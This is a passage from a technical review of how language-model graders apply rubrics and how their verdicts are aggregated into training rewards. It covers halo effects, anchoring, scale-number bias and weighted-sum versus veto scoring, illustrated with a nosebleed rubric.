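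Their clearest example is the grammar scale for essays by English learners. Its levels differ mainly in how common errors are, described as "throughout", "many", "some", "minimal" or "few". The raters had trained on essays by learners in grades 8 to 12, so they knew roughly how many errors were "many" for that group. The models had only these words and a note from the researchers that the top level meant "native-like facility". Jev and the language models matched the human label on 0.4% to 19.0% of essays, while the raters matched each other on 50.4%. The cohesion levels mention features that a reader can point to, such as transitional words. On that scale, the models matched the label on 36% to 45% of essays, and the raters matched each other on 45%.

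Raters used the same written criterion to judge how interesting the chatbot replies in two collections were. In one collection, they gave the top level of a three-level scale in 59.4% of their ratings, and the models scored the replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels lower than people did. In the other, raters gave the top level in 34.7% of ratings, and the gap was at most 0.31 levels. The raters may have judged each reply against the others in its collection, a standard that isn't in the criterion.

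A model can also lose marks for following a criterion's text faithfully, if the test treats human labels as correct and the raters departed from the text. One criterion asked whether a reply made good use of a supplied fact, but some conversations had no supplied fact. Raters marked all 18 replies in those conversations "met", perhaps because there was nothing to leave out, while Jev marked 16 of them "not met". Raters were also sometimes stricter than the text, rejecting self-contradictory replies under a criterion that asked only whether the meaning was understandable.

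Some labels look like ordinary mistakes. For example, two of three raters called an answer "entirely accurate" although it claimed that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. Rao and Callison-Burch list this as a possible example of raters giving the top level too freely. It is at least as likely that the raters didn't know the claim was false.

The explanation is exploratory, because the researchers identified the conventions by examining the models' errors. They also wrote their own versions of the criteria for the graded scales and compared these with the raters' instructions only for the essays, so elsewhere a convention that seemed unwritten may have been in instructions the models never received. Shared training data or a tendency to avoid top scores could also produce similar gaps.

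Perplexity's Decider, another classifier, is a partial exception. It received the same essay criteria without examples, yet in one setup it matched the human label on 51.0% of all essay scores, about as often as individual raters did. It also gave "met" to 16 of the 18 replies that lacked a fact, as the raters had. So a model grader can agree with people even when the text leaves out a convention. How Decider did this is unknown. Its published training sources include human labels from one of the other datasets, but these don't explain its essay results.

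### Open texture and discretion

The words of a rule can settle some cases and leave others open. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but the word "vehicle" leaves it unclear whether roller skates are banned. Hart called this feature of general language "open texture" and argued that judges must use discretion in unclear cases. Ronald Dworkin objected that broader legal principles still bind judges when no rule settles the case.

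"Tells them to seek urgent care now" also has both clear and doubtful cases. "Call an ambulance" meets it, "see a doctor next week" doesn't, and "phone your doctor within the hour" is doubtful. On Hart's view, the writer left the doubtful case open, so the grader has to make a choice. Someone closer to Dworkin might say that the criterion's purpose still favours one answer. The father takes a blood thinner and has bled for 30 minutes, so the purpose is to get him examined quickly, and a phone call may not achieve that. A grader can reason this way only if it is given the user's question, and some graders aren't.

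He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often model graders disagree about general rules. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude and turned them into requirements, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood." Five open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters each, judged whether chatbot responses from 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For each response, the researchers calculated the entropy of the verdicts:

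disagreement = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the share of models that gave verdict v. With two possible verdicts and logarithms to base 2, disagreement is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the responses. On two rules, one about recognising a right to universal equality and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit, the models disagreed on more than 85%. These figures include mistakes as well as ambiguity, since a model that misreads a clear rule also disagrees with the others.

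The researchers then wrote 12 instructions telling the models how to interpret the rules, based on principles that judges use to interpret statutes. One was to read a rule narrowly, keeping close to its words, and another was to read it broadly, according to its purpose. Without such instructions, the models tended to read most rules broadly. The researchers tested the instructions on 5,000 conversations with the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. On all five, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models were given no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

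Restricting the permitted interpretations can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues argue that it can't. If nine of ten interpretations lead to "met" and one to "not met", the entropy is 0.47. If an instruction leaves only one interpretation on each side, the entropy rises to 1. Researchers therefore have to measure an instruction's effect rule by rule, as He and colleagues did. Even when an instruction makes the verdicts more consistent, the chosen reading may not be the one the rule's author wanted.

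In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied discretion in preference labels. For each pair of responses, they checked which one each principle favoured. The relevant principles might agree (consensus), disagree (conflict), or not be decisive (indifference), and the labeller has to use discretion in the last two cases. In two public safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers measured how much discretion labellers had, which principles they prioritised, and how often they chose against a consensus. They concluded that labellers had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily.

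*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) objects to calling it discretion when a labeller picks one response although every relevant principle favours the other. The labeller has more likely misread or ignored the principles. Likewise, a rubric grader who awards credit for half of a compound criterion isn't using discretion, because the criterion's wording already determines the verdict.

A rubric removes one source of discretion by fixing each criterion's relative weight in advance. The grader still has to interpret each criterion, so changing the grader can change what a criterion means even if the rubric stays the same. Buyl and colleagues found a similar problem with preferences. Reward models trained on human labels could closely reproduce the labellers' priorities among principles, but the priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from the labellers'.

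### What splitting, examples and quotations can fix

A compound criterion such as "lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose" can be split in two, so that a response with half of the advice can earn half of the credit. Splitting could address between 36% and 53% of the false credit that Mahmoud and colleagues found, depending on whether cases with a missing reason are included, but they didn't test it. They did test grading each criterion in a separate request, which doesn't split compound criteria, and agreement with medical experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

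Splitting can also settle some disputes about interpretation. If the Thai regulation had given separate points for the conclusion, the good-faith argument and the citation of Section 1023/1, the examiners would have had much less to disagree about. They disagreed about how many points the citation was worth, which the rubric's writer would still have to decide, but only once, for all candidates. Splitting doesn't help with "urgent care now", because the doubt is about the meaning of a single phrase.

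A writer could clarify an unclear criterion by adding a borderline example, such as saying that "phone your doctor within the hour" doesn't count as urgent care. This helps because it changes the rule. Only someone with the authority to decide what the criterion means can supply the example, and a model that invents one is only choosing an interpretation. There is little direct evidence on adding borderline examples. The short examples that slightly improved grading for Sharma and colleagues weren't specifically borderline cases. Rao and Callison-Burch propose giving graders a sample essay for each level, which would test whether missing conventions explain the low scores, but they haven't tried it.

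Writing examples for tens of thousands of criteria would be expensive. Some conventions, such as whether an implied statement counts, apply to every criterion, so a developer can state them once in the grader's instructions. He and colleagues also built a system that rewrites ambiguous rules automatically. A model judges cases under each of the 12 interpretations, and another step revises the wording to reduce disagreement among the verdicts. They report significantly more consistent verdicts, although a revision can make verdicts more consistent by settling on a meaning the rule's author didn't intend.

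The grader could be required to copy the words that satisfy a criterion before answering "met", and a program could check that those words appear in the response. This should work best at preventing credit for claims the response never makes, since the grader would have no sentence to copy. For a compound criterion, the grader would need a quotation for each part. Loose matches would be harder to prevent, because a grader that confuses the bridge of the nose with the soft part would quote the sentence about the bridge. None of these studies tests the idea. The graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments already had to explain every verdict and still gave false credit, so any benefit would have to come from requiring exact words.

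A quotation can't resolve an unclear rule. In the Thai study, the graders already agreed about what the essays contained, so quoting the good-faith argument would not have changed the outcome for A, B and C. A stronger grader or a majority vote can settle the matter only by silently choosing one reading.

Developers therefore need to find the unclear criteria before training, and disagreement among models does not reveal all of them. On the Thai question with the missing citation, alpha was 0.68 among the three leading models but −0.34 among the examiners, who disagreed more than chance would predict. Developers who checked only those models would have judged the regulation fairly clear. Some of the models' agreement may have come from the reference answer, since their alpha over all 15 essays fell from 0.77 to 0.47 without it and to 0.57 without the regulation. Having two or three qualified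 people grade a sample independently, then asking them why they differed, would have exposed the gap.

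## Influences on a verdict other than the rule

A grader can understand a criterion and still give a verdict that the criterion's wording doesn't support. An answer about the father's nosebleed might get credit for mentioning warfarin when it doesn't, because the rest of the answer is good. This is the halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression influences the scores for separate criteria. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in human ratings in 1920. Researchers have since looked for it in model graders, and have also tested whether verdicts depend on the other criteria in the prompt, the numbers on the scale, or a score from an earlier round of grading.

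### Measuring the halo effect

Scores on different criteria can correlate without a halo effect. Students who organise their essays well often punctuate well too, so even a perfect grader's scores for the two would correlate. Researchers therefore have to estimate how much of the correlation comes from the essays themselves and examine what remains.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this in a preregistered analysis of 12 model graders and 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam. Each grader scored an essay on five competencies in a single call, with up to 200 points for each competency. A statistical model then predicted every score from the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the gap between the actual and predicted scores.

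Sunkavalli measures halo as the average correlation between residuals across all pairs of competencies. A residual is the difference between the grader's score and the model's prediction. If the model predicts 120 points on two competencies and the grader gives 160 on both, each residual is 40 points. One such essay is little evidence of halo, but if a grader's residuals on different competencies rise and fall together over hundreds of essays, a shared impression is probably influencing the scores.

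The correlation between residuals averaged 0.264 across the 12 graders, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. If the residuals were pure error, five criteria with that average correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.4 independent votes under the formula from Shen and colleagues.

That average is hard to interpret on its own, as Sunkavalli found when comparing the graders with people. The first comparison used trained raters of English school essays, whose halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26, and the model graders seemed to show somewhat more halo on average. But the two groups had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the models score two of the English essay sets on the raters' criteria, and analysed people and models together. This time, the models showed less halo than the people on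 average.

| English essays | Halo of model graders | Halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' measured halo rose sharply in the second analysis, even though their scores were the same in both. This is probably because the statistical model estimates an essay's quality from whichever raters it includes. With only two raters, one rater's general liking for an essay raises its estimated quality, which hides part of the halo. When the analysis includes 11 models that tend to agree with one another, the same liking shifts the estimate less, so more of it is measured as halo. Sunkavalli warns against comparing halo figures from studies with different calibrations or essays, and leaves open whether models have more halo than people. The second comparison came only after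 a reviewer had questioned the first.

### Telling criteria apart

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much graders distinguish between criteria. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, using a separate prompt for each criterion. Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated the same summaries.

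For each group of people and each model, the researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha between every pair of criteria, treating the two criteria as two raters. A high alpha means the two criteria received nearly interchangeable scores. The average was 0.45 for the crowd workers, 0.05 for the experts, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen. By this measure, the models separated the four criteria about as clearly as the experts did.

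The experts' scores for consistency and fluency tended to agree with each other (alpha 0.43), while Gemma's did not (alpha −0.42). On fluency, both models agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. Haldar and colleagues suggest that their prompt may have contributed, because it penalised formatting problems and every summary was in lower case. If so, the models may have followed the written instructions more closely than the experts did.

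A low alpha doesn't rule out a halo effect either. Alpha depends on the level of the scores as well as on whether they move together. A grader that always scored fluency two points above coherence would get a low alpha, even though one score determined the other. So these results are compatible with the halo effect that Sunkavalli found, especially since Haldar and colleagues graded each criterion separately.

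### One call for all criteria or one call each

When a language model grades several criteria in a single call, each verdict probably affects the next, because the model chooses each word in light of everything it has already written. By the fourth criterion, its input includes its first three verdicts and explanations. Grading each criterion in a separate call removes those earlier verdicts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate calls are common when verdicts serve as training rewards. The grader still reads the whole response in every call, so its overall impression can still affect each verdict.

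Sunkavalli tried separate calls with six of the cheaper graders. Halo fell for five of the six, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This doesn't show that the scores became more accurate, because the correlation between residuals would also fall if separate calls merely added random error to each score.

Tests of accuracy have had mixed results. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 12 models compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, the model chose the better response or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Using a separate call for each criterion lowered macro-F1 against human choices by an average of 0.2 points when the models gave only verdicts, and by 3.0 points when they wrote a rationale before each verdict. Seeing the full list may help a grader tell which flaws belong under which criterion. If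 naturalness has its own entry, for example, awkward phrasing clearly shouldn't count against truthfulness. That wouldn't explain why the loss was so much larger with rationales.

Zhang and colleagues found that graders that gave a verdict before explaining it recognised more of the criteria that responses met than graders that explained first, but also credited responses with more criteria they had not met. They suggest that a weaker grader's mistaken explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict.

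Rao and Callison-Burch tested their three low-priced language models on nine sets of human verdicts, grading the criteria one at a time and all together. The choice significantly affected accuracy in only 2 of the 27 comparisons. Grading one criterion at a time cost 1.82 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.56 times as much with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The cost rose much less than the number of requests, presumably because the grader writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way.

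Peng and colleagues found that grading several criteria together reduced accuracy most on long coding logs, which also take more compute to reread for each criterion. A single call therefore looks safest for short responses, and separate calls are most likely to be worth the extra compute on long ones.

### Whether the overall verdict follows from the criteria

Some graders score each criterion and also give an overall verdict, which developers may use as a reward. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how closely such verdicts follow from the criterion scores, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. For each question, the grader compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same call. The researchers converted all six judgements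 to a five-point scale.

Their measure, schematic adherence, is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that a regression on the criterion scores can explain. The simpler of their two regressions is

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error.

Fitting chooses the weights *b* that make the squared errors as small as possible. The explained share is then

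R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between each overall verdict and the average).

The other regression adds squares and products of the scores, which allows for patterns such as style mattering more when the answer is correct. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values, and the unexplained share is one minus that value.

| Grader | Unexplained share of overall verdicts |
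|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't describe current graders. How to interpret a low figure will remain relevant for longer.

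The figure near 90% may reflect noise. Some of that noise came from processing the output. Without reasoning, about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores were unreadable, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's, and the researchers recorded each unreadable score as "no preference". That probably isn't enough to explain such a high figure. The grader may also have responded to something outside the five criteria, such as length, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore it.

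A grader can also get a low score by following its instructions. The prompt told graders to consider how much each criterion mattered for the task before giving the overall verdict. Suppose that in two tasks, answer A is more accurate and answer B has better style. A grader could reasonably choose A if the task is a question about tax law and B if it is a birthday poem. The criterion scores are the same but the overall verdicts are opposite, so no single set of weights can predict both. The second regression doesn't help, because it has no information about the task.

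A later paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), attributes low adherence mainly to weaknesses in the benchmark's design rather than to nearly random failures by a particular grader. But the graders in the table differed enormously on the same benchmark, so the choice of grader must matter too. The later paper also measures bias as the square root of the unexplained share, which counts reasonable differences in weighting as bias. Repeating the same judgements would show how much of the variation is noise, and fitting separate weights for each kind of question would show how much comes from the task.

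High adherence doesn't prove that the grading was careful either. A grader with an extreme halo effect might decide which answer it prefers and then give that answer the same score on every criterion, and its adherence would still be perfect.

Feuer and colleagues also report rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, and conclude that graders can't meaningfully tell the criteria apart. Given the low adherence, graders seem to form one impression, score all five criteria from it, and then largely ignore it in the overall verdict. But the two results may use different units of analysis. The adherence regression uses single judgements, and Feuer and colleagues don't state whether the correlations use those or each model's average over many questions.

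Averaging can greatly increase the correlation between criteria. Suppose each score is the model's general quality plus independent noise, and two criteria have a correlation of 0.1 over single judgements. Over averages of 500 questions, their correlation would be about 0.98. The models in the test ranged from GPT-4 to a model with 125 million parameters, and a much stronger model will usually score higher on correctness, completeness and style alike. If the correlations do use averages, they mostly show that some models are better than others, and provide little evidence about halo in single judgements.

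The same caution applies to their check on separate calls, in which grading criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of models mostly intact. A stable ranking doesn't show that comparisons between individual responses stayed the same.

### Severity and the numbers on the scale

Graders also differ in how severely they score work of the same quality. On the ENEM essays, Sunkavalli found that average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it, on a scale of 1,000. All 12 graders correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation would not show how severe a grader is. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. A constant shift does not affect GRPO, but it can change which responses pass a fixed threshold, or make a policy seem to get worse when only the grader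 has changed.

The numbers on a grading scale can influence a verdict. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the numbers while keeping the description of each level. On a five-point scale, if 5 originally meant "excellent", 1 now does. A grader that follows the descriptions should give the reversed number, and subtracting that number from 6 should recover the original score.

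To allow for ordinary variation between runs, the researchers also ran the original scale twice. They then calculated

deficit = agreement between two runs on the original scale − agreement between the original and reversed scales.

The table shows results for four of the seven graders on news summaries.

| Grader | Agreement on repeating | Agreement after reversal | Deficit, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
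| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemma appear almost equally robust after reversal, but Gemma is much more consistent when nothing changes, so the reversal affected it more. Across seven graders and five benchmarks, consistency was lower after reversal than with no change in 34 of 35 cases, and by more than two points in 30.

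For six of the seven graders, the numbers had the least effect on verdicts about consistency, which a grader can check against the article, and the most on verdicts about coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that criteria are more robust when they can be checked against an outside reference, though they note exceptions. On another benchmark, safety was among the most affected qualities even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

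The test shows that the numbers affect verdicts, but not that the ordinary scores are wrong. A scale on which 1 is best is unusual, and some of the mistakes may occur only on that scale. Averaging the original and converted scores agreed slightly better with human ratings than a single run did in 13 of 14 cases, but it took twice as many runs. The experiment didn't cover criteria with yes-or-no verdicts, which have no numbered levels.

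### Seeing an earlier score

When a model revises an answer, the grader may receive the previous score along with the new version. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing the previous score affects the new one. The term "anchoring" comes from a human bias in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen.

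Eight models scored 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, many times each. In one condition, the grader saw no history. In another, the prompt described the text as a revision. In the third, the prompt also gave an attempt number and a previous score drawn at random from below the acceptance threshold of 4. A grader that judged only the text would give the same average score in all three conditions.

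Adding the full history lowered the average score for seven of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell the most, by 0.71 points, and the share of responses it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.41 points, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the previous score, because the third prompt also added the attempt number. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt described a revision, and 4.36 with the full history. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect on that task as one of 3.9, so the grader wasn't simply moving towards the earlier score. On a summarisation task, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. The graders didn't know that the earlier scores were random, and a low score from a previous grader would normally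 be some evidence of a problem. But a grader applying a rubric is supposed to judge whether the response meets the criterion, regardless of a previous grader's opinion.

Instructions didn't reliably prevent the effect. On the summarisation task, the full history lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt. The drop was 0.46 points when the prompt told the grader to ignore the history, and 0.63 when it asked the grader to first analyse each criterion separately.

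The warning worked better in a test with real business messages, which GPT-4.1 had to classify as compliant, drifting from the rules, or prohibited. On 219 messages that an earlier classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong earlier label. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. Kapetanovic and colleagues advise the more direct approach of leaving irrelevant history out of the grader's prompt. They don't recommend either instruction as a general remedy.

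## Combining the verdicts into one reward

Even when every verdict is correct, training needs one number for each response. Most methods get it by adding up weights, and much recent work on aggregation tries to fix the problems that addition causes.

### The weighted sum

In the version that *Rubrics as Rewards* uses, a response earns the weight of every requirement it meets and every fault it avoids:

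score = weight earned / total weight of all criteria, ignoring minus signs.

The weights in the nosebleed rubric are 10, 5, 3, 8 and 2, which total 28. HealthBench instead subtracts penalties from the score and divides the result by the sum of the positive weights alone (20 here), as in the standard formula from *RAR^2*. It also limits the result to between 0 and 1, according to the pseudocode in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025). The table applies both formulas to the four earlier responses and a new one, E.

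| Response | Avoided faults earn points | HealthBench formula |
|---|---|---|
| A: misses only the word limit | 26/28 = 0.93 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| E: misses only the pinching advice | 23/28 = 0.82 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| D: meets every requirement but says to stop warfarin | 20/28 = 0.71 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| B: misses only urgent care | 18/28 = 0.64 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| C: urgent care and little else | 18/28 = 0.64 | 10/20 = 0.50 |

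A single wrong verdict can change this ranking. If a lenient grader credits B with recommending urgent care, B scores 28/28 and overtakes both A and E, which do tell the family to get help.

The choice of formula usually makes no difference to GRPO. Before clipping, a HealthBench score here is always (28 × the other score − 8) / 20, and GRPO removes differences in scale and offset when it calculates advantages. The choice matters for very bad responses because HealthBench's formula raises negative totals to 0. An answer that exceeds the word limit and only tells the family to stop warfarin totals −8, so it gets 0, the same score as an equally long, useless answer that does no harm. The other formula gives them 0 and 0.29, so training can still favor the harmless answer.

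Both formulas depend on whether "met" is good or bad for each criterion, and the examples in *Rubrics as Rewards* are inconsistent about this. In the sodium bicarbonate rubric, the pitfall is that the response "does not mention" a risk, so "met" is bad. In the boric acid rubric, the pitfall is that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, so "met" is good. Both have a weight of −1, so a program that subtracted a point for every "met" pitfall would penalise a boric acid answer for avoiding the mistake. For training with a weighted sum, the researchers say they phrased pitfalls positively and weighted them 0.9, compared with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

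### Compensation between criteria

When criterion scores are added together, success on some criteria can make up for failure on others, which researchers call compensation. Response D gives a dangerous instruction but still scores higher than B, because avoiding that instruction is worth eight points and the urgent-care criterion is worth ten. Doctors might disagree about which response is worse, but whoever set the weights probably did not have this comparison in mind.

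*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested how far gains on some criteria could offset losses on others in a medical reward. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming a concrete checklist item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore drop its key advice, name one extra item, and score higher. The paper attributes this to the sum giving the same credit for a criterion however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water may add as much to the reward as a correct decision about urgency, and a policy can learn the reminder far more easily.

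Rubrics also tend to list many things an answer should contain and few it should avoid, so adding material usually raises the score. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has the grader set a new weight for each fault, large enough that committing it lowers the score by at least as much as the answer could gain by meeting more of the positive criteria. If the warfarin fault had a weight of 20, B would score 30/40 and D 20/40. The drawback is that the grader now influences the weights as well as the verdicts.

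Some criteria should count only if another criterion is met. Suppose a response says to stop a nosebleed by pinching the bony bridge of the nose for ten minutes without letting go. It meets the criterion for duration, but the advice is useless because the place is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) replaces the flat list of criteria with a graph of these dependencies for each prompt, and calculates the reward from the probabilities that the graph implies. This helps only if the graph contains the right dependencies.

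### Vetoes and all-or-nothing scoring

A veto stops a response from offsetting certain failures with credit from other criteria. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, cancels all positive rubric credit when a response falls into a listed pitfall. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for medical AI, gives zero to any answer with a critical safety error. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a response gets nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. With vetoes for omitting urgent care and for stopping warfarin, B and D would score zero, while A, E and C would keep their scores.

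Vetoes make grading errors more damaging. Suppose a rubric has five essential criteria, and for each one the grader fails 5% of the responses that meet it. If the errors are independent, a response that meets all five loses its entire reward 23% of the time. If the reward were a weighted sum, each error would remove only that criterion's weight. A veto is therefore safest for criteria that the grader judges reliably.

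All-or-nothing scoring extends the veto to every criterion, so a response gets 1 if it meets them all and 0 otherwise. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared this with two other rewards for training a model to follow instructions. All-or-nothing scoring produced the best overall result, 58.1, compared with 53.6 for the share of criteria met and 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two. The researchers point out that all-or-nothing scoring also matches how instruction-following benchmarks are scored, which may explain part of its lead.

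When the list of criteria is long, responses that meet all of them may be too rare to learn from. If a policy meets each of ten independent criteria 80% of the time, it meets all ten in 11% of its responses. About 40% of groups of eight responses would then contain no success, and GRPO would learn nothing from those groups. With 20 criteria, 91% of groups would contain no success.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a compromise called ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups. In medical triage, the groups are ruling out emergencies, investigating the problem, and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer would delay urgent care. Credit in one group can still make up for failure in another.

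The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with several rewards, then scored its answers on physician-written criteria they had not used in training.

| Training reward | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 |
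| ProRubric, partial credit within groups | 36.3 |

The untrained model scored 54.1, so better aggregation recovered only part of what training had lost. Strictness doesn't seem to have caused the improvement, because partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing groups. The paper concludes that the better rewards all avoid scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results.

However, the experiment changed what the grader judged as well as the arithmetic, because the grader gave one verdict for each group. A group is in effect a long compound criterion, and graders often give credit for such criteria even when a part is missing. On science questions, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which rewrites each group as a single description, recovered 7.5.

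### Tied scores

Five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only six possible totals, so a group of eight responses must contain a tie. Unequal weights allow more totals, but B and C still tie. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy, didn't separate the responses in a group at all, because every response received the same verdict.

Sometimes every response in a group gets the same reward. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that this almost always happened because the rubric had become too easy for the policy, so every response met every criterion, rather than because all of them failed. Coarse scoring can also cause ties. In ProRubric, merging all the criteria into one group gave every response the same reward in about two-thirds of the sampled sets.

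*ConRub-Med* (2026) breaks ties with direct comparisons. If all eight responses to a medical question have the same reward, it pairs them at random and shows a grader each pair in both orders, along with the full list of criteria. The grader chooses the better response each time. A response that wins both times gets an advantage of +1, and the other gets −1.

Another option is to use the grader's probabilities. *Rubric-Arrow* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces each verdict with the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false". A criterion the grader accepts with 95% probability contributes 0.9 times its weight, and one it accepts with 60% probability contributes 0.2 times its weight. This makes ties rare, but a grader's confidence is not the same as how well a response meets the criterion.

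Confidence also gives some criteria more influence than their weights suggest. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* measures this with a criterion's "gain", the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. The scores compare the grader's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on a logarithmic scale. If the gain is 20 for the word limit and 5 for urgent care, the word limit has four times the influence at equal weights.

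Equalising the gains made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the grader, the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the researchers used the true labels to rescale the scores. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Limiting extreme scores instead raised the share to 77.2%. The researchers split each group's scores into a low and a high cluster, then moved any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer median. With plain yes-or-no verdicts, the share was only 31.4%, because the measure counts a tie between unequal responses as an error.

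The limited scores also worked better as a reward. A model scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after training with the original scores, and 52.2 after training with the limited ones.

### One score from the whole rubric

In implicit aggregation, the grader returns one score for the whole rubric, so developers don't have to choose numerical weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* compared it with explicit aggregation by weighted sum on medical and scientific questions. Its implicit grader saw each criterion with a label such as "essential" or "optional" and rated the response from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall, and the researchers describe fixed weighted sums as sometimes "brittle". The overall score also did better on the physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, by 36.7 to 26.0.

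A grader that sees everything at once can adapt to the case. It can treat "stop the warfarin" as a disaster in D and ignore an answer running slightly over the word limit in A. No fixed set of weights can cover every such combination.

Implicit scoring makes the reward hard to audit. If a weighted sum gives B a high score, a developer can look up the verdicts and find the false credit for urgent care. If an implicit grader gives B 8 out of 10, the developer can't tell whether it wrongly credited B with recommending urgent care or detected the omission and gave a high score anyway, and there is no weight to correct. A developer could collect separate verdicts for a sample of responses, but these wouldn't necessarily explain the overall score, since Feuer and colleagues found that some graders' overall verdicts bore little relation to their own criterion scores. Implicit scoring doesn't eliminate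 ties either. *Rubrics as Rewards* trained on 16 responses to each prompt, which can't all get different ratings on a ten-point scale.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes an informal theoretical case against overall judgements. Suppose two responses differ on one criterion out of ten. A comparison on that criterion alone reflects the full difference, while an overall comparison with equal weights reflects a tenth of it. Under the paper's assumptions, the information a comparison gives about one criterion falls with the square of the number of criteria, so the overall comparison would give about a hundredth as much. This argument concerns how much the reward reveals about a single criterion. An overall score could still be the better guide to the quality of the whole response.

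### Criteria that count twice

Overlapping criteria reward one quality several times. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example with two answers about longer hours. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative, but its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria, so it scores higher when all criteria have equal weight.

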